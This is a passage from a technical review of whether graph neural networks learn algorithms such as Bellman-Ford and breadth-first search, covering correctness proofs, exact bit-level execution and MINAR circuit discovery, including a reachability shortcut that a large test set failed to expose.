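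In their experiments, the choice of penalty affected accuracy more than graph size did. With the new penalty, the error was 0.0032 or 0.0033 at every size from 64 to 1,024 nodes. With an unweighted sum of absolute values, it was 0.0053 to 0.0061. With a penalty on the squared parameters, it was 0.013 to 0.037 and differed widely between the three training runs.

Proofs can also establish failure without testing every size. Wittig and colleagues show that no standard message-passing network can approximate the total weight of a minimum spanning tree (the lightest set of edges that connects all nodes), or shortest-path distances when the source node is unmarked.

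A six-node example shows why the spanning tree is a problem. In one graph, edges of weight 1 join the nodes into a ring. In another, they join the nodes into two separate triangles. In both graphs, edges of weight 10 join every remaining pair. Every node then has two edges of weight 1 and three of weight 10, so a message-passing network gives the same output for both graphs. But the lightest spanning tree weighs 5 in the first graph and 14 in the second, so the network must be wrong by at least 4.5 on one of them, however it was trained.

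Marking the source node solves the problem for shortest paths. In the experiments, it reduced errors from between 0.82 and 0.99 to below 0.004. Marking one node is not enough for spanning trees in general, which need a more powerful design.

The researchers acknowledge that, apart from special cases like Bellman-Ford, their general theorem guarantees that a suitable training set exists but does not construct it. Finding one may take a great deal of computation. A low enough loss on that set certifies that a trained network is correct at every size, but they do not prove that gradient descent will reach such a loss.

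### Exact execution with binary numbers

The theorems on training loss allow small errors. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (January 2026) aims for no error by storing everything as bits.

The training set consists of single instructions, not graphs. Each instruction specifies what a node should output when a certain group of its bits has a certain pattern. Many small networks learn the same instructions from different random starting parameters, and the design averages their outputs. A fixed step function then turns each average into a 0 or a 1. As long as the average is on the right side of the threshold, the bit is exactly right, so no small error passes to the next round.

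This design combines messages with a sum, but without the leaks that made sums fail at high degrees. It rounds messages before summing them, so each node adds exact zeros and ones and small errors cannot accumulate. Each node also writes its message into a slot that no other node within two edges uses, so the sum never mixes two messages. When rounding was moved to after the summation, accuracy fell as complete graphs grew from 3 to 15 nodes, which did not happen with the original order.

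The main theorem covers any algorithm in which nodes repeatedly compute and exchange messages, provided that memory, message length and degree are bounded. The researchers also work out the instructions for four algorithms. The guarantee for message flooding, which spreads a message to every node, has no limit on the number of nodes. Breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford need a different identifier for every node. With *l* bits per identifier, their guarantees cover at most $2^l-1$ nodes, which is 1,023 for 10 bits and about a million for 20. The bit length is fixed before training, so raising the limit requires retraining.

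The guarantee also assumes infinitely wide networks and holds only with high probability. To keep that probability the same, the number of averaged networks must grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes, even for message flooding. This number also grows quickly with message length and degree, and is already calculated to be in the thousands when both are below 10. The researchers could therefore train networks only for message flooding. In their main experiment, they tested these networks on all trees with seven nodes, and accuracy reached 100% once they averaged enough of them.

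The theorem shows that a network can learn to follow given instructions without error. The training examples spell out every instruction, so these networks did not discover an algorithm.

### Finitely many states

Discrete states can also make a proof possible without infinitely wide networks. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's 2024 design restricts a network's states to combinations of finitely many predefined states. If the next state also depends on only finitely many possible inputs, someone can check every case.

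Suppose a network for breadth-first search stores only one bit per node and combines the bits of each node's neighbours by taking their maximum. A node's next bit then depends only on its current bit and that maximum, so checking the four combinations of these two bits is enough to establish correctness on graphs of every size.

| Node's bit | Maximum of neighbours' bits | Correct next bit |
|---|---|---|
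| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a trained network gets all four cases right, it performs breadth-first search correctly on every graph. All bits are correct at the start. If they are correct after some round, every node falls under one of the four checked cases in the next round, so they are correct after that round too. The argument holds for any number of nodes, any degree and any number of rounds. It also shows that the network follows the same steps as breadth-first search, because every intermediate state is correct.

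More states mean more cases, but the number can remain manageable. If there are $k$ possible states and a node's update depends only on its own state and on which states occur among its neighbours, there are at most $k \cdot 2^k$ cases, or 10,240 for 10 states.

The check requires the aggregation to have finitely many possible results. Taking the maximum of bits meets this condition, but summing them does not, because a node may have any number of neighbours holding 1. Bellman-Ford is also difficult to check because its distances can take infinitely many values. A designer can limit the number of bits in each distance, which also limits the graphs covered, or use fixed operations for addition and comparison, which builds more of the algorithm into the network.

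For a finite list of cases to cover a network, everything the network carries from round to round must also be discrete. In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's breadth-first search networks, the marks were always 0 or 1 but the hidden vectors were not discrete, so no finite list could have covered those networks.

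## What has been found inside networks that pass the test?

Researchers can look for an algorithm inside a trained network by reading all its parameters and recording every number it computes. This is difficult because even a small network has thousands of parameters, and most of them may have no effect on a given answer. A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task by itself, and removing it destroys that behaviour. If the circuit is small enough, a person can write down what it computes and compare that with the algorithm.

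### How MINAR finds a circuit

MINAR, which He and colleagues published in February 2026, is by their account the first attempt at automated circuit discovery in graph neural networks. It represents a network as neurons, which each compute one number, and the connections between them, which each have their own parameter. A neuron has a separate value at each node of the input graph, but MINAR looks for one circuit that all nodes share.

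The most direct way to measure a connection's importance is to remove it and run the network again, but this takes a separate run for every connection. MINAR estimates the effect from pairs of inputs instead. Each pair consists of a normal graph and a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges but different numbers. For shortest paths, the corrupted copy has weight 0 on every edge and swapped starting values, so the source gets 1,000 (the stand-in for infinity) and every other node gets 0. At each node, the score of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is

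$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron *i*'s values on the normal and the corrupted graph, $\psi_j$ is the value of neuron *j*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the network's two outputs. A connection scores highly if the corruption changes the signal it carries and the output is sensitive to the neuron that receives it. MINAR averages these scores over all nodes of a graph and then over many graphs, and takes the absolute value of the result. A slower variant averages the sensitivity over 20 steps between the corrupted input and the normal one.

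To build the circuit, MINAR starts with the highest-scoring connection. It finds the path from an input to an output that passes through this connection and has the highest total score, then adds the whole path to the circuit. It repeats this for the next connection not yet included. The resulting circuit can always run as a network on its own. Earlier methods, which mostly collected the highest-scoring connections, often produced disconnected pieces.

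### Ten connections out of 18,240

He and colleagues first applied MINAR to a two-layer network trained on two steps of Bellman-Ford. They used the training procedure of Nerem and colleagues, who proved which parameters such training should produce if the loss gets low enough. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes, and the 300 test graphs had up to 200. MINAR found a circuit that uses 10 of the network's 18,240 connections.

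| Version of the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | about 21,871 |

The very large loss in the last row shows that some of the network's outputs were close to 0 without the circuit, not that distances were wrong by thousands. The loss adds up |1 − correct distance/output| over the nodes within two edges of the source. If the correct distance is 5 and the output is 0.001, that node adds 4,999, while an output that is far too large never adds more than 1.

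Ten is the smallest number of connections that can do the task in this design. *M* and *U* have two layers each, so a distance passes through four connections in each of the two rounds, and each round needs one more to bring in the edge weight. With so few connections, the circuit can do little more than add a multiple of the edge weight to a multiple of the distance, and the aggregation then takes the minimum. The circuit's low loss shows that these multiples are close to the right ones. This is good evidence that the network matches the algorithm's operations and not just its outputs. Networks trained from four other random starting points had circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

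It was also an easy case for a circuit finder. Ranking the connections by parameter size, without any corrupted inputs, led to the same ten. The recipe's penalty pushes unnecessary parameters towards zero, so the result is readable largely because of the training.

Another experiment shows more about what training can produce. He and colleagues also trained a network without the usual edge of weight 0 from each node to itself, which left *U* to compare the old distance with the best offer from a neighbour. MINAR found a circuit of 17 connections that does this roughly as follows, where *a* is the best offer and *b* the old distance:

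$$\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

If *a* is 7 and *b* is 5, this gives 7 − 2 = 5. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 7, it gives 5 − 0 = 5.

The learned version is slightly inaccurate. The neuron that checks whether *a* is larger than *b* computes 0.5905*a* − 0.6102*b*, which is positive only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than about 3.3%. If the old distance is 100 and the best offer is 102, the correction stays at 0 and the node takes the worse value, 102, unless another part of the network compensates. Training produced a part of Bellman-Ford that the designer normally supplies, and the parameters show how it works and where it should fail.

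### Reachability computed from distance

The second network learned two tasks at once, shortest distances and reachability. For reachability, each node also received its starting value for breadth-first search. The network had two layers, so "reachable" meant at most two edges from the source. It scored 100% on reachability in test graphs of up to 200 nodes.

MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections among 18,432, almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The main addition is a connection from the distance signal to the reachability output. The parameters give

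$$\text{reachability output} = -0.2927 \times \text{signal} + 2.6463,$$

where a positive output means "reachable". The signal is the internal number that represents the node's distance. So the circuit does not search the graph for reachable nodes at all. It computes the distance and checks whether it is small, and it makes no use of the starting values supplied for breadth-first search.

On its own, the circuit had a loss of 0.0499 on distances and an accuracy of 98.31% on reachability. When He and colleagues removed it from the network, reachability accuracy fell to 82%, the score you would get by calling every node reachable. They describe the rule as a shortcut that even a large test set of unfamiliar graphs did not reveal. Networks trained from four other starting points learned the same rule.

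The training recipe may have encouraged the shortcut, because it penalised the size of the parameters and so favoured solutions with fewer connections. The shortcut needs only one more connection than Bellman-Ford, while a separate search would need its own chain of about eight through the two rounds.

### A test with two nodes

The formula's output is zero when the signal is 2.6463/0.2927, or about 9.04. Above that value, the formula implies that the circuit would classify a node as unreachable even if it is right next to the source. He and colleagues did not test for this error.

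| Signal | Reachability output | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | reachable |
| 5 | 1.18 | reachable |
| 9 | 0.01 | reachable |
| 10 | −0.28 | unreachable |
| 20 | −3.21 | unreachable |

The network multiplies the signal by another parameter, *c*, to get the distance, so the answer changes at a signal of 9.04, or a distance of about 9.04*c*. The paper's text does not give *c*, but the training graphs suggest a lower limit. Most of them are paths with whole-number weights of up to 4 on one edge and up to 5 on another, so their distances go up to 9. If the circuit classified all of these nodes correctly, *c* must be at least about 1. It could be much larger, which would move the error to longer distances.

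The simplest test for the error uses a graph with two nodes and one edge. Breadth-first search ignores edge weights, so the second node is reachable whether the edge has weight 1, 10, 100 or 900. If the network uses the shortcut, its answer should change to "unreachable" as the weight increases. The weight has to stay below 1,000, which stands in for infinity. Another test would change only the starting values for breadth-first search and keep the distance inputs the same. This would change the answers of a network that searches, but not of one that uses the shortcut.

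The large test graphs were poorly suited to finding this error. Apart from small cycles and trees, they were complete graphs and Erdős-Rényi graphs with edge probability 0.5, which offer many routes between any two nodes. If the weights in a complete graph are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the shortest route of at most two edges averages about 40% of that maximum with 5 nodes, but only about 8% with 200. Distances shrink as these graphs grow, so a rule that fails at long distances is less likely to fail on larger graphs. The longest distances in the test set probably came from its smallest graphs.

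The paper reports only that the test weights were random, so it is unclear whether any test distance passed the threshold. The circuit's errors suggest that some may have. It got 1.69% of nodes wrong, and these were most likely reachable nodes at long distances, since the signals of unreachable nodes start from 1,000 and should be far above 9.04. If so, connections outside the circuit must have corrected these answers in the whole network, and they might do the same in the two-node test, at least for a while. The paper doesn't report which nodes the circuit got wrong, so the prediction is less certain for the whole network than for the circuit.

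### Is it a shortcut or a sensible method?

There is a good case for the network's method, because a node has a finite distance exactly when it is reachable, and a programmer who already had the distances would not run a second search. In the five-node example at the start, the nodes that breadth-first search has reached after each round are exactly those with a finite Bellman-Ford distance, so a simple decoder could read every step of breadth-first search from the distance signal. The network could match breadth-first search in its outputs and steps and differ only in its operations, adding edge weights and taking minimums where breadth-first search only passes on a mark.

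This defence works only within a limited range. The circuit should check whether the distance is below 1,000, but it uses 9.04*c* as the limit instead. Unless *c* is above 100, there are distances for which the network would output a correct finite distance and also classify the node as unreachable. The method is a valid reduction of one problem to another, but its threshold is badly placed, and nothing in the design required a limit lower than 1,000.

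So the network has learned reachability for short distances but probably not for long ones. It has not learned breadth-first search, if that means carrying out the algorithm's operations. The perfect test score did not distinguish between learning reachability and learning breadth-first search.

### When did the network learn the algorithm?

He and colleagues also looked for circuits at earlier stages of training. The first network, which was trained only on distances, did well on large graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). It already contained a working circuit at that point, but this circuit was much larger than the final one. The final circuit's ten connections did not work by themselves until about epoch 3,000.

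| Stage of training | Connections in the circuit | Circuit's test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| Epoch 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

Success on large graphs came at almost the same time as the fit to the training data, and the circuit was pruned later. This differs from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and does well on new data only much later.

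A small example shows why a circuit can shrink without changing what it computes. Suppose a network passes on a distance of 10 through five neurons that each carry a fifth of it. Testing one of these neurons alone gives 2, which is wrong, although the five together give the right answer. If each neuron has an incoming and an outgoing parameter of 0.447, the ten parameters add up to 4.47. A single neuron with two parameters of 1 produces the same output, and its parameters add up to only 2. The penalty therefore favours moving the whole signal to one neuron. That neuron then passes the test alone, but the function is the same as before.

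Whether the network learned Bellman-Ford at epoch 1,000 or epoch 3,000 therefore depends on what counts as learning it. The answer is epoch 1,000 if correct outputs are enough, but if the operations must match too, it depends on whether the 73 connections performed the same additions and comparisons in a more spread-out form. He and colleagues found that the extra connections were a necessary part of the early circuit. In other networks, researchers have found leftover circuits that memorise training data or apply crude rules until further training removes them. The absence of such leftovers here supports the earlier date, although He and colleagues did not derive a formula for the 73 connections as they did for reachability.

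The epoch at which the final circuit starts to work is a poor substitute for that missing analysis. It shows when ten particular connections could do the job alone, but other connections that training later removed may have done it earlier. Running the networks from epochs 1,000 and 3,000 repeatedly on their own outputs would be more informative.

Pruning took even longer in the network without edges from each node to itself. It too did well on large graphs early on, but its final circuit did not work alone until around epoch 18,000. At epoch 10,000, the circuit still had 20 connections, and the ones that training later removed helped compare old and new distances. Stopping training once the test score was good would have produced a network with almost the same accuracy but a circuit that was harder to understand.

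### Comparison with a compiled algorithm

MINAR searches a network for whatever computation it contains. Researchers can also build a reference network that performs the expected computation and check whether the trained network resembles it. Saldyt and Kambhampati built their reference networks by neural compilation, which translates a program directly into network parameters.

In the small compiled network for Bellman-Ford, each node's vector has four entries: its distance, whether it has been reached, the preceding node on its route and its own identifier. The attention weights select the reached neighbour that offers the shortest distance. A node with no reached neighbour selects itself and stays unchanged. The compiled network for breadth-first search works the same way but selects the reached neighbour with the lowest identifier.

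Part of the mismatch between the trained networks' attention and the compiled attention could come from arbitrary choices in the compiled network. If a node has three reached neighbours, the compiled network gives all the weight to one of them. A trained network that gave each a third would detect just as well that the node is reachable, and its decoder might then pick the right preceding node, but its attention would look very different.

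The standard design has no direct route for edge weights into the nodes' vectors, though a faithful version of the algorithm would use one. When Saldyt and Kambhampati added this route, average accuracy on Bellman-Ford on larger graphs rose from 86.59% to 90.67%, and the standard deviation between trained networks fell from 5.97 to 1.40 points. But the best network improved only from 92.24% to 92.72%, so the best networks evidently did almost as well without the route.

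Networks trained without hints in the same study averaged 98.74% on breadth-first search and 90.14% on Bellman-Ford, so high accuracy did not depend on having seen the intermediate states.

Another experiment took networks with the compiled parameters, which were already exact, and trained them in the ordinary way. Average accuracy fell to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other, but results varied widely with the order of the training examples, and at least one network still had 100% accuracy. Training can therefore move a network away from an exact algorithm as well as fail to find one. This makes it less surprising that trained networks don't resemble the compiled ones, and it suggests that a fairer comparison might use a reference network that spreads the same computation over more neurons.

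### Rules written as logical formulas

An older approach designs the network so that people can read part of it. In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) required a network to express its state through yes-or-no concepts they had chosen, such as "has a visited neighbour". The training labels included the correct value of every concept. A small final part of the network computed the answer from these concepts alone, and software turned that part into a logical formula.

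The researchers tested this on breadth-first search, Kruskal's algorithm and graph colouring, in which neighbouring nodes must have different colours. They then replaced the final part of each network with the extracted formulas. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers on graphs of 100 nodes, averaged over five training runs.

| Algorithm | Nodes in training graphs | Network | Extracted formulas |
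|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring | 20 | 99.10% | 99.08% |
| Kruskal | 8 | 91.29% | 91.15% |

The formulas for breadth-first search and graph colouring therefore held on graphs five times larger than those in training. For breadth-first search, all five networks produced the same rules: a node becomes visited if it has a visited neighbour, and the search continues as long as some unvisited node has a visited neighbour.

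This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chosen concepts already contained much of the algorithm. Each node counted as its own neighbour, so "has a visited neighbour" was the same as the correct answer for the next step. The formula shows that the final part of the network copied this concept to the output. It does not show how the rest of the network, where the graph computation takes place, computed which nodes had visited neighbours.

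The colouring rules are more informative because they combine several concepts. In this algorithm, nodes take turns in order of priority, and each takes the first colour that none of its neighbours has. So the correct rule is that a node takes colour 5 when colours 1 to 4 all appear among its neighbours. When large parameters were penalised and the least relevant concepts were removed, every colouring rule was correct in four of the five runs. In the fifth run, the rules contained one unnecessary clause.

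Without these measures, some of the extracted rules were wrong. One rule for colour 5 checked for neighbours with colours 2, 3 and 4 but not colour 1. These rules still got 98.93% of the final colours right on 100-node graphs, compared with 99.08% for the better rules. Correct and faulty rules thus scored almost the same on graphs five times larger, presumably because the cases in which they differ were rare in the test graphs.

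Georgiev and colleagues left out shortest-path algorithms because yes-or-no concepts cannot express sums and minimums.

### What circuits can miss

A circuit explains what a network does, including its mistakes. He and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks for the largest test of MINAR, using graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. On 80-node graphs, the network was right 98.25% of the time on breadth-first search, 82.55% on Bellman-Ford and 36.42% on depth-first search. MINAR found circuits that reproduced much of the network's behaviour with only a small fraction of its processor's 99,712 connections. But a circuit that faithfully reproduces a network with 36% accuracy on depth-first search does not carry out that algorithm.

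The researchers compared circuits for different tasks, each with less than 1% of the connections. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford, which all use edge weights, overlapped strongly. So did those for depth-first search, bridges and articulation points, whose standard methods all rely on depth-first search. This may help explain why training on related tasks together can improve results. But no one has derived a formula from these larger circuits, so it is still unclear what procedure the network uses for breadth-first search, even though it scores highly on that task.

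The result also depends on the chosen corruption. If the corrupted shortest-path graphs had kept their edge weights and swapped only the starting values, the connections that bring in edge weights would have scored 0. MINAR would have ranked them last, although Bellman-Ford cannot work without them. The problem is more serious for bridges and articulation points. The only numbers in those inputs are node position values, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, and the corruption set them to 0. If a network ignored the positions and found every bridge from the graph's structure, all its connections would score 0. He and colleagues suggest changing the graph's structure as a possible alternative for such tasks.

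Averaging can also hide important connections. If a connection matters at only one node in 100, its average score is a hundredth of its score at that node. Because MINAR takes the absolute value only after averaging, a connection that raises the loss on half the graphs and lowers it equally on the other half scores 0. The seven-task experiment computed scores on graphs like the 16-node validation graphs, so it could have missed connections that matter only on larger graphs.

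Researchers have measured the accuracy of one of MINAR's scoring methods on other kinds of network whose circuits are known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* cites a published median AUROC of 0.910 for this method. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen connection outside it. In a network with 18,240 connections and a ten-connection circuit, an AUROC of 0.910 would mean that the average circuit connection ranks behind about 1,600 connections outside the circuit. MINAR did far better on the Bellman-Ford network, where the training penalty had already made the circuit easy to find.
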